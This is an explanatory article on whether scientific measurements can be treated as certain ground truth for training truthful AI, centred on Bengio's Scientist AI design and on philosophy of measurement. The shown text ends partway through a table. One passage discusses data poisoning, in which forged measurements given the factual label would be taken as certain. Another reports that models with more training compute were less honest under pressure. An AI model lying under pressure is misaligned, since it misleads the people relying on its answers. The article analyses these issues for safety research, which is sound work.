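# Can scientific measurements serve as unquestioned ground truth for training truthful AI?

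## What is ground truth, and why train an AI on measurements?

In machine learning, ground truth means the reference answers that developers use to train or test a model. A program that learns to find tumours in scans needs scans already labelled by a doctor or from a biopsy, and its error rate is how often its answers differ from those labels. The source of reference answers is much less clear for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, because it learns from text and people write many false things.

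Scientific measurements are an obvious candidate for ground truth. The most developed proposal to use them this way comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI. Its training data presents most text as a record that somebody said something, and presents a small set of statements, including direct measurements, as fact.

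### Learning from text

A language model's training begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

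Suppose a hundred web pages discuss what happens if you smash a mirror. Ninety say you will have seven years of bad luck, and ten say you will have broken glass. A model trained to predict this text gets the best score by giving the superstition a probability of 90%, because the score depends on how often each answer appears and not on whether it is true. As *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, puts it, "Mimicking text is a different goal than accurately modeling the world."

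The mirror example comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a well-known test of 817 questions that some people answer falsely. The paper calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" when a model gives it because its training text makes that answer likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in the example answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless. The largest version, 500 times the size, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model in the study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

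Those scores are now out of date. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trend has reversed, with still larger models doing better on the test as they grow. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) says that later stages of training, in which developers reward good answers, also reduce common misconceptions. But pretraining itself still copies errors from the text, and error-free text would not fully solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in an error-free text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern to learn.

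Pretraining appears to have some tendency of its own to favor truth over error, but that tendency can disappear when the errors are consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the wrong solutions contained random slips, a model with 86 million parameters (tiny by current standards) put 59% on the correct one. When the wrong solutions all followed a single consistent false rule, the figure was just under 49%, which amounts to no preference. The pattern has exceptions, since a different kind of false rule did lose out to the correct one, and algebra exercises differ greatly from the open web. Still, the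 result fits the stubbornness of popular misconceptions, since people who believe one, such as the mirror superstition, all make the same mistake.

Repetition also sways models after training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people and places. The models generally favoured a government source over a social media user, but when the researchers included the user's table twice, all 13 favoured the repeated version, even though no new source supported it.

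### Truth, honesty and calibration

So a developer who wants a truthful model needs reference answers from somewhere other than popularity. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, point out that ground truth looks like a plain set of observed facts and yet is always something that people have chosen. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had 40 workers pick the better of several answers, with truthfulness as one criterion, and the workers often disagreed. Careful reference sets draw disagreement as well. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer on 100 of their questions, the researcher departed from the official answer on 7. (They suspect that haste explains some of this.)

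How a model should use its reference answers depends on whether the developer wants it to be truthful or honest. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if what it says matches the world, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. "Belief" is a loaded word for a machine, but Ren and colleagues make it workable by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it. They pressured a range of models to state falsehoods, then asked the same models about the same facts in neutral terms. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest about them (−0.60).

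Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that a model can be honest in their sense and still be wrong. For example, a model that has learned a mistaken measurement as fact will honestly report the mistake.

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% probability are true, and likewise at every other level. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning can pass a simple version of this test without knowing anything about the coming weather, so calibration is much weaker than knowledge. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities. The person asking may not see those probabilities, because a model can state a 60% guess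 as fact.

Checking calibration also requires ground truth. The forecaster's predictions are checked against the weather, and a language model's claims are checked against reference answers. If 5% of those answers are wrong, yes-or-no claims that deserve 99% confidence will seem to be true only about 94% of the time, and training the model to close this gap will fit it to the errors.

### From reports to probabilities

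Scientist AI aims to estimate the probability that a statement is true given all the evidence. The terms for this come from Bayesian statistics, and an everyday example is enough to introduce them.

Suppose you want to know whether the corner shop is open. You cannot see it from home, so whether it is open is a latent variable, something you never observe directly and have to infer. Before asking anyone, you put the chance that it is open at 60%, based on its usual hours, and this is your prior. Then Ana tells you the shop is open and Tom tells you it is closed. Ana is right about such things nine times in ten, and Tom seven times in ten.

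If the shop is open, Ana is right and Tom is wrong, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.162. If it is closed, Ana is wrong and Tom is right, which gives 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.028. Dividing 0.162 by the sum of the two products gives about 0.85. This is your posterior, the probability you assign to the shop being open after taking the reports into account.

Conditioning means updating on a statement as certain. In the example, you conditioned on "Ana said that the shop is open" and "Tom said that it is closed". You can safely be certain of both because you heard them, and neither establishes whether the shop is open. You could also have trusted Ana completely and conditioned on "the shop is open". Its probability would then be 1, and Tom's report could not lower it.

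The arithmetic assumes that Ana and Tom make their mistakes independently. If five more friends tell you that the shop is open, but all five heard it from Ana, you have learned almost nothing new. Bengio applies the same reasoning to larger groups in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. If many people say that the Earth is flat, a shared false belief explains this better than a flat Earth does, given everything else we know about the planet. The argument depends heavily on that other knowledge. A model with only testimony would often struggle to tell whether a widely shared belief is true, and measurements are a natural place to look for help.

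### What a measurement contains

The international rules for measurement come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of eight scientific and standards bodies that includes the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) distinguishes the measurand, the measured value and the uncertainty. When you weigh flour on a kitchen scale, the measurand is the quantity you intend to measure, here the mass of the flour in the bowl. The measured value is the result, say 500 grams. The uncertainty is the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement, which you might state as a range of 498 to 502 grams with 95% probability. If such ranges are sound, about one in twenty still misses the true value.

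A value without its uncertainty is incomplete, according to a note in JCGM's vocabulary entry for *measurement result*, although many fields give only the number when the uncertainty is too small to matter. The number also comes from a procedure, which CEOS, the international committee on Earth observation satellites, describes as usually detailed enough for an operator to follow. To weigh the flour, a person sets the empty bowl on the scale, presses zero, pours, waits for the display to settle and reads it. Under JCGM's entry for *measurement*, the instrument must also be calibrated and somebody must first have described the quantity. Philosophers of science have long disputed how much theory such a description assumes. A sentence like "The flour weighs 500 grams", which could enter a training set as fact, leaves out most of this information.

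Measurements go wrong in two different ways. One is random error, which JCGM defines as error that varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. People usually assume it averages out to zero. If you weigh the same 500 grams five times on a slightly jittery scale, you may read 499, 501, 500, 502 and 498. The average is 500, and taking more readings will generally bring the average closer to the true value.

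Now take a scale that always reads 20 grams high. The five readings become 519, 521, 520, 522 and 518. They agree with one another as well as before, and a thousand more would only make you surer of 520. This is systematic error, which JCGM defines as the part of the error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when you repeat the measurement. You can subtract the 20 grams if you know about them, but often nobody does, and the readings alone can't reveal the error. To find it you need a reference weight, a second scale or some other outside check, which you then have to trust instead. Krestnikov's experiment found a similar pattern in training, where scattered mistakes partly cancelled out but mistakes that all followed one rule mostly did not.

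The stated uncertainty is only a partial safeguard, because it covers only the sources of error that somebody thought to include. JCGM's guide says that evaluating uncertainty is neither routine nor purely mathematical, and that the quality of a result ultimately depends on the understanding and diligence of the people who produce it.

### Useful, better, or beyond question

Even so, measurements are appealing as an anchor. The scale shows the same number to a baker who hopes for 500 grams and to a customer who suspects they are getting less. Anyone who doubts the number can weigh the flour again, and JCGM treats agreement between measurement results as the basis for reproducing scientific findings. A reading can also contradict the person who takes it, and that kind of correction is hard to get from text alone. Munn and colleagues imagine a machine trained only on European texts from before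 1500, which would still place the Earth at the centre of the universe.

These are good reasons to consider measurements useful evidence, and decent reasons to consider them usually better evidence than testimony, though a careful witness can be more reliable than a careless reading. They don't show that measurements are beyond question, but people can easily move from the first two claims to this one without noticing.

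In the shop example, Ana's word is useful evidence because she is more likely to say "open" when the shop is open than when it is closed. A camera on the shop door that is right 999 times in 1,000 is much better evidence. If it shows a closed door, your 85% confidence that the shop is open drops below 1%. It can't drop to zero if the camera has any error rate. You get zero only if you condition on "the shop is closed" instead of treating the picture as evidence about the door. The kitchen scale that reads 20 grams high is also useful, because it can tell half a kilo from a kilo and is more accurate than most people's guesses by eye, but its reading of 520 grams for half a kilo is still wrong.

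The 80,000 Hours summary of Bengio's proposal first says there are "strong independent grounds" for the verified statements, which is a claim about good evidence. Shortly afterwards it calls them "ground truth", which sounds more like a claim that they are beyond question. Evans and colleagues warn more generally that any mechanism for deciding what is true will make errors, and that enshrining one as the arbiter could make those errors harder to correct. Bengio and colleagues do not argue that instruments never err, but a training method can treat a measurement as beyond question without anyone arguing for it, by conditioning on the measured result as true.

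## How does the Scientist AI proposal turn measurements into facts?

Bengio and colleagues divide Scientist AI into three stages. The first converts raw sources, such as web pages, books and laboratory data, into short labelled records, and it labels measurements as facts. The second trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how probable any statement is given all the records, and this training treats the measurements as certain. The third is a layer of software around the Predictor that either releases an answer or withholds it.

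### Two kinds of record

All three stages work with statements, which are sentences in ordinary language, mathematics or code that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not statements. The first stage turns such sentences into statements by adding who said them, as in "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

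Recording who made a claim also makes false claims usable as training data. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives the example of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but a model can safely learn that he wrote it.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "epistemic contextualization" for turning measurements into facts. They define a contextualized dataset as one in which every record is worded to show whether it is a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said or wrote something, along with the source, venue and time.

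The proposal treats data as communication acts by default, so nearly everything on the internet becomes a record of somebody saying something. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for converting the data but provide no finished algorithm. How software would tell a direct measurement from a sentence that reports one is still an open question.

Scientist AI also uses the factual form for hypotheses, so "Compound C has property P" could be a verified record or an open question whose probability the Predictor must estimate. The form means only that the statement is about the world rather than about what somebody said. A statement becomes certain when it enters the dataset as a record.

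### One flat-Earth claim in the pipeline

Bengio and colleagues use an example from the Flat Earth Society, which explains falling objects in its FAQ by claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The first stage stores this as a communication act, which is a true record that the society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025.

During training, the Predictor has to account for the record. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might help, for example that the society's members share a mistaken belief. Whenever a record reports that somebody asserted a claim, the Explainer must also include the truth of that claim as a latent variable. In this case, it must include "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", written in the factual form. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this forces the network to assign the claim a probability without assuming it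 is true. Without the rule, a model could become very good at predicting what flat-Earthers write but never estimate whether they are right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Predictor starts with a 1% probability that the Earth accelerates upward. The flat-Earth society would say so with a probability of perhaps 95% if it were true and 90% if it were false. Its claim would therefore raise the Predictor's estimate only to 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.891), or about 1.05%. Copies of the same FAQ on other websites would raise it even less, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect each repetition to mainly teach the model about the people who repeat it.

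Measuring free-fall acceleration at different latitudes can test the claim. It is about half a percent greater at the poles than at the equator, while a flat Earth moving upward in one piece would give the same value everywhere. Dropping a ball in one place doesn't help, because it gains speed relative to the ground at about 9.8 m/s² on either account. If the difference between the poles and the equator has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the society is right (an extra mechanism might explain it) and 99% if it is wrong, the measurement lowers the probability of the claim from 1.05% to about 1 in 93,000.

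That one measurement had a much larger effect than the FAQ because the calculation assumed that acceleration is greater at the poles.

When a user later asks about the claim, the Predictor can answer directly. It can also average its answers over several sets of latent statements from the Explainer, which is slower but should be more coherent. The Explainer only selects the statements, and the Predictor assigns all their probabilities.

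In the last stage, the guardrail, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. The software compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.7. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the user gets "noprediction" instead of a number. An answer about the flat Earth would presumably pass. For a question about chemicals or medicines, the harm estimate comes from the same Predictor as the answer, so it depends on the same records.

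### Where certainty enters

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior:

P<sub>n</sub>(·) = P<sub>0</sub>(· | D<sub>n</sub>)

P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, which is meant to be broad and to favour theories with shorter descriptions. D<sub>n</sub> is the dataset of n records, and P<sub>n</sub> is the posterior after conditioning on them. Training minimises a penalty that is zero only when the Predictor's answers match P<sub>n</sub>.

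Conditioning on the dataset D<sub>n</sub> gives every record in it a probability of 1. For a record x, the posterior is the prior probability of "x and D<sub>n</sub>" divided by the prior probability of D<sub>n</sub>, and the two priors are equal because D<sub>n</sub> contains x. Both "the FAQ stated that the Earth accelerates upward" and "free-fall acceleration is greater at the poles" therefore get a probability of 1. The network's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1 to keep training numerically stable, but Bengio and colleagues describe this as only a training convention. The target itself can be exactly 0 or 1.

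The mathematics does leave a place where doubt could have entered. Bengio and colleagues use one variable for which statement was selected as a given record, and another for whether that statement is true. Knowing only that "the flour weighs 520 grams" is in the dataset would leave open what the flour weighs. They close the gap by assuming that "only true things are observed", and add that contextualization ensures this. In symbols:

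if X<sub>i</sub> = x for some i, then v<sub>x</sub> = 1

where X<sub>i</sub> is the statement selected as record number i, and v<sub>x</sub> is 1 if x is true and 0 if it is false.

This assumption is mild for communication acts. A program that saves a web page with its address and the date will rarely record the page's contents incorrectly, although forgeries and misattributions do happen. The assumption is much stronger for measurements, because it has to cover the instrument, its calibration, the sample and whatever analysis produced the number. Contextualization can add a label to a kitchen scale's reading, but it can't establish whether the scale is accurate.

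The records must also be compatible with one another, because Bengio and colleagues define the posterior only where the prior gives the dataset a probability above zero. Two laboratories might report the length of the same metal bar as 10.01 and 10.03 centimetres. Both records are true as communication acts, but if the dataset treated them as exact facts about the bar's length at the same moment, they would contradict each other and the posterior would be undefined.

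### What the authors concede

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization "may introduce rare errors", such as mis-specified observations. They recommend data-quality checks to flag suspicious records. In safety-critical uses, they want the system to express more uncertainty or abstain.

The checks seem the more promising remedy. Abstention works when the system is uncertain or expects harm, and the posterior has no uncertainty about its own records. If a false measurement gets past the checks, somebody has to add the doubt from outside. It is also not obvious that the errors would be rare. A scale that reads 20 grams high can put a false statement about the flour into the dataset even if the conversion software copies every digit correctly. (Recording what the display showed would avoid this particular problem, at the cost of saying less about the flour.)

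Bengio and colleagues also list insufficient data, a bad prior and misspecification as reasons the posterior can be wrong. Misspecification means that the model's assumptions do not fit the world. A false record fits most naturally under misspecification, since the model assumes that no records are false.

Their safety theorem has the same limit. It concerns the chance that training produces a "dangerous" Predictor, defined as one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that always abstains. The theorem states that

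probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with similar training penalties. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and C<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody can yet compute either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

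This definition uses the posterior P<sub>n</sub>'s estimate of harm, not the harm that would actually occur. Suppose the dataset records as fact that a chemical is lethal only above 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, when the real figure is 5. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would probably rate a dangerous dose as harmless. The guardrail would then release the answer, and the Predictor would still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

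Bengio and colleagues also discuss data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material for a model to learn from. Contextualization offers some protection, because the model takes a planted web page only as evidence that somebody wrote it. But this protection depends on how the data is labeled. When an audience member asked about this at Bengio's 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he said that developers would be very careful to reserve the factual label for data they know to be true, and that they would need to secure data collection. If a forged measurement still got the factual label, the model would treat it as being as certain as a genuine one. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design does not rule out attacks on the contextualization software.

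### Which measurements qualify?

Much therefore depends on which measurements get the factual label, and the descriptions of the verified tier differ.

| Where the description appears | What counts as fact |
|---|---|
| Definition of a contextualized dataset, Bengio and colleagues | A "directly measured value" |
| Outline of the accuracy argument, same paper | "Verified measurements" |
| Reply to an objection, same paper | Observations from medical studies and "replicated experimental measurements" |
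| Example of a verified fact, same paper | "The Earth orbits the Sun" |
| 2025 talk, Bengio | Proven theorems, but not claims in scientific papers, which are communication acts |
| Interview with 80,000 Hours | That "such scientific data was observed" |

"The Earth orbits the Sun" is about as safe as a scientific statement gets, but astronomers infer it rather than measure it directly. They rely on many observations, including the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars, and on a theory of how bodies move. If the statement belongs in the verified tier, that is because somebody judged the evidence conclusive. Bengio and colleagues allow the pipeline's designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning, but they also treat communicated scientific theories as communication acts, so that the model need not accept the current consensus as ground truth. It is hard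 to see how both policies apply to the Earth's orbit, which was once a disputed theory and is now the consensus.

Scientific papers raise a more practical problem, because most people find measurements there. Suppose a laboratory finds that a new compound melts at 135 °C. If the laboratory gives its data file to the developers, the number might enter the dataset as a fact. If the pipeline finds the number in the laboratory's published article, then under the rule in Bengio's talk, it counts only as something the laboratory said, even though it comes from the same measurement. A data file is also a record that somebody made, so at some point a person or a program has to decide to drop the words "the laboratory reported that".

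A drug trial shows how far the label might stretch. Consider four statements:

1. The blood pressure monitor displayed 142.
2. The patient's systolic blood pressure was 142 mmHg.
3. Blood pressure fell by 8 mmHg more in the group that took the drug than in the group that did not.
4. The drug lowers blood pressure.

Each statement needs more assumptions than the one before. "Directly measured" seems to cover the first and probably the second. "Observations from medical studies" might well include the third. The fourth is a conclusion, but so is the Earth's orbit, and a designer might consider the two equally settled if the drug has been in use for decades.

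Under a narrow interpretation, the tier would stop at the second statement and admit only data whose origin the developers can check. This should limit false records without eliminating them, but it would also leave the model short of facts. Bengio said in his talk that the factual form will not supply much training data. He told 80,000 Hours that for most topics people would want predictions about, such as history, psychology and what people actually want, there is no ground truth and usually only communication acts. Measurements also provide little evidence without context. A blood pressure of 142 is not evidence about a drug without information on who took the drug, and that information may itself come from a report.

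The model would then have to apply what it learned from measurements and proofs to topics where its training data contains only testimony. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work, partly because the compulsory latent variables give the model practice with factual statements on every topic. They describe this expectation as an empirical premise that still needs validation.

On a broad reading, the tier would also include replicated results and well-established conclusions. The model would have facts about many more subjects, including medicine, where people would most want to use it. But the developers would be deciding what is true on many more questions, and the model could not revise their decisions. It could weigh a disputed theory against the evidence only if nobody had entered that theory as fact. The number of false records would depend on how often measurements and replicated findings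 turn out to be wrong.

The narrow reading better fits the definition and the rule that most sources default to communication acts, while the broad reading fits the examples. Nobody has written the sorting rules yet, so the proposal is compatible with either reading, but the assumption that only true things are observed is far riskier on the broad one.

### Why have a verified tier at all?

The simplest way to avoid false facts would be to store everything as a communication act, so that the model would be certain only about who said what. Bengio and colleagues have several reasons for also storing some data as facts.

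The proposal treats measurements as facts mainly because of how people will question the model. A model asked what an expert would say may imitate the expert, including any bias or deception. Scientist AI is supposed to answer factual questions instead, which ask whether a statement is true, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might accept only such questions. For this to work, the model needs to learn that "X is true" means something different from "people say X". The compulsory latent variables give it practice, but nobody can directly check its estimates against the right answers. Measurements, proofs and program outputs come with answers, so they provide what Bengio and colleagues call a direct training signal for answering factual questions.

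Measurements also let the model compare theories by how well they fit observations rather than by how many people support them. In the flat-Earth example, the observation was the difference in free-fall acceleration.

The third reason is about meaning. A latent statement has no example with a correct answer attached, so the network might give it a private meaning that differs from the ordinary one. Bengio and colleagues argue that a statement gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A private meaning might fit some of these but would be unlikely to fit them all. When asked at the 2025 talk which part of the research would be hardest, Bengio named this possible drift in meaning. He said he had arguments against it but could not completely rule it out.

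These are good reasons to show the model measurements in the factual form, but weaker reasons to give each one a probability of exactly 1. The model can learn what "true" means from records that could be wrong, and such records can still support one theory over another.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, presents it as a mathematical framework, and Bengio and colleagues leave the empirical validation of contextualization to future work. They suggest giving a model the same claim in the factual form and as a communication act, and checking that the answers differ where they should. They also suggest checking that paraphrasing or translating a claim leaves its probability unchanged. The full design starts from a randomly initialised network, but a language model retrained on contextualized data could provide earlier evidence.

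LawZero now has more resources for such work, but no experiment on sorting measurements from reports appears to have been published yet. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

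## Can a measurement be stated without assuming a theory?

The narrowest version of the verified tier would hold only "directly measured" values. "Directly" suggests that these values don't depend on any theory, and philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about whether such values exist. Most now think they don't, but also think this is less alarming than it sounds. They use the term theory-ladenness for the dependence of observations, or of their interpretation, on theoretical assumptions.

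According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), a nurse's thermometer reading is evidence about a patient only if a thermometer of that kind, used in that way, responds to the patient's temperature well enough. The reading's value depends on that assumption being true, even if the nurse has never thought about it.

### Theories inside instruments

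The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the classic case that measurements in physics depend on theory in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, written in the early 1900s. The physiologist Claude Bernard had advised experimenters to leave their theories outside the laboratory and record the bare facts. Duhem thought this was hard but possible for someone who cuts a nerve and watches whether a limb still moves, but impossible in physics, because nobody can adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without theory. A physicist handles an apparatus of glass and metal, but reasons about an idealised one in which the height of a mercury column stands for a temperature. Physiologists rely on the same theories when they use a thermometer. Duhem concluded that stating the result of an experiment is generally "an act of faith in a whole group of theories".

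This affects how experiments test theories. Isaac Newton had proposed that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem's point was that the result refutes only the whole package:

if H, A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>k</sub> are all true, then O is true  
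O is false  
so at least one of H, A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>k</sub> is false

Here H is the projectile hypothesis, the A's are all the other assumptions, and O is the prediction that light is faster in water. If O is false, we can't conclude from logic alone that H is false, because the error could be in one of the A's. Duhem believed that physicists could have kept the projectile hypothesis and changed another assumption. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a faulty organ from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

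Testing a theory against a measurement also relies on assumptions about how the instrument works. When a thermometer reading contradicts a theory, either the theory or the thermometer may be at fault, and researchers have to judge which is more likely. Assigning the measured value a probability of 1 in a dataset rules out a fault in the thermometer in advance.

Duhem saw nothing illogical in trusting instruments when using accepted theories rather than testing them, as when someone measures a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb. Many measurements in a verified tier would be of this routine sort. But Scientist AI is also supposed to use its measurements to compare theories, and Duhem saw a difficulty in relying on instruments for that purpose.

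### Seeing, naming and inferring

Later philosophers widened the argument, and "theory-ladenness" now covers at least three claims. Theory may shape what people perceive, it may shape what their words mean, and people may need it to infer a quantity from a reading.

The claim about perception goes back to the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who wrote in 1958 that "Observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)*, 2011). Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, supported a similar view with a psychology experiment. People who briefly saw a trick playing card, such as a black four of hearts, reported a normal card and described it correctly only after repeated showings. Scientists make the same kind of mistake. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes of falling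 drops from memory, and drew them as symmetrical stars. When he switched to photography in 1894, the photographs showed irregular splashes. Some of his old drawings had also shown irregular splashes, but he had dismissed those as accidents.

Experiments could test how strongly theory affects perception. Votsis (2018), in *Theory-ladenness*, describes two designs. In the first, by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, volunteers from many cultures learn made-up words from examples and counterexamples. If almost everyone learns a word quickly, the concept behind it counts as theory-neutral. In the second, by Votsis himself, 20 experts and 20 laypeople each draw copies of 12 scientific images, such as electron microscope pictures of cells. Everyone then matches the 480 drawings to the originals. If experts and laypeople make the same matches, they presumably recognise the same patterns, despite the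 experts' knowledge. Votsis expects the groups to differ, if at all, only on the images that are hardest to tell apart.

These tests have been proposed, but there are no results. Votsis also accepts that agreement between observers does not guarantee truth, though he argues that truth is the best explanation for it. Even a good result would do little to show that thermometer readings are free of theory, because Schurz intends his test to pass concepts like "round fruit" and to exclude concepts like "magnetic field", which people can apply only with the help of instruments or theory.

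The claim about perception matters least when an instrument makes the observation, because a camera has no expectations about splashes. But people still decide where to point the camera and which pictures to keep.

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend are associated with the claim that the words in an observation report get at least part of their meaning from the speaker's theory. Somebody who thinks of heat as a fluid and somebody who thinks of it as the motion of molecules may both write "temperature" and mean different things by it. The chemist Joseph Priestley taught his rival Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by adding nitric oxide to it in a tube over water and watching the water level. Priestley took the change in level as a measure of the gas's phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Lavoisier eventually took it as a measure of the gas's oxygen, though both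 men reported the same water levels.

The shared records remained valid after the dispute over phlogiston, but a sentence giving the gas's phlogiston content would have been false, since phlogiston does not exist. Instruments don't remove this problem, because a sensor puts out a voltage or a row of digits, and somebody has to attach a word and a unit to it before a language model receives the measurement.

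Duhem's claim about inference applies fully to instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration, so the same digits can support a different outcome if the assumptions change.

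### How do you check a thermometer?

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang studied this inference in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The first temperature readings were hard to justify, which is easy to miss now that reading a temperature is routine.

To make a mercury thermometer, you mark the height of the column in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divide the distance into equal parts. This assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. You could check by plotting its volume against temperature, but for that you need a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, puts the problem in general form:

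1. We want to know a quantity X, here temperature.
2. We cannot observe X, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, here the height of the column.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
4. To test the law we would need values of both Y and X, and we do not have X.

Thermometers filled with different fluids can agree at 0 and 100 °C but disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. The boiling point of water was also hard to fix. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that the best thermometers of the 1770s differed on it by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then boiled explosively at 112.2 °C.

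De Luc also tried to find the right thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should have come to 40. In the mixture, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and he concluded that mercury was the best. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's theory implied that it was lower. De Luc needed a theory of heat to test the thermometer, and nobody could settle which theory was right without a good thermometer.

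In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, without trying to show which thermometer was right. Mercury thermometers failed this test. At a temperature that his air thermometer put at 350 °C, mercury in one kind of glass read 354 and mercury in crystal read 360.5. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 °C up to about 340 °C. The test needs hardly any theory of heat, only the principle that an object has one temperature at a time.

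That was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, but it did not prove them correct, because instruments of one type can all share an error. Regnault's air thermometer also had a mercury thermometer inside it, for a small correction. Chang found something similar among early methods for measuring furnace heat. According to the NYU notes, he judged each alternative to Josiah Wedgwood's clay gauge to be as poorly established as the gauge itself, and thought the alternatives' main strength was that they agreed with one another.

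The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. Realists reply that this view makes it hard to explain what scientists mean by measurement error, or why newer methods tend to be more accurate. The history of thermometry fits the realists better. It also shows that scientists reached today's temperature scale by repeatedly correcting standards they had provisionally trusted, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. They could do this because they treated every thermometer's readings as open to revision.

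### From a display to a drug

A modern digital thermometer relies on all of these assumptions, and its user adds more. As in the blood pressure example, the table goes step by step, here through four statements from a hospital's test of a fever drug, and lists what each step assumes beyond the rows above it.

| Statement | Added assumptions | What could make it false | What it tells a model |
|---|---|---|---|
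| The display showed 37.9 | Somebody copied the digits correctly and filed them under the right patient and time | A typing error, a mixed-up file, an invented entry | What one small screen looked like |
| The probe was at 37.9 °C | The sensor responds to heat as its designers expect, and its calibration still holds | A drifting sensor, a failing battery | The temperature of the tip of an instrument |
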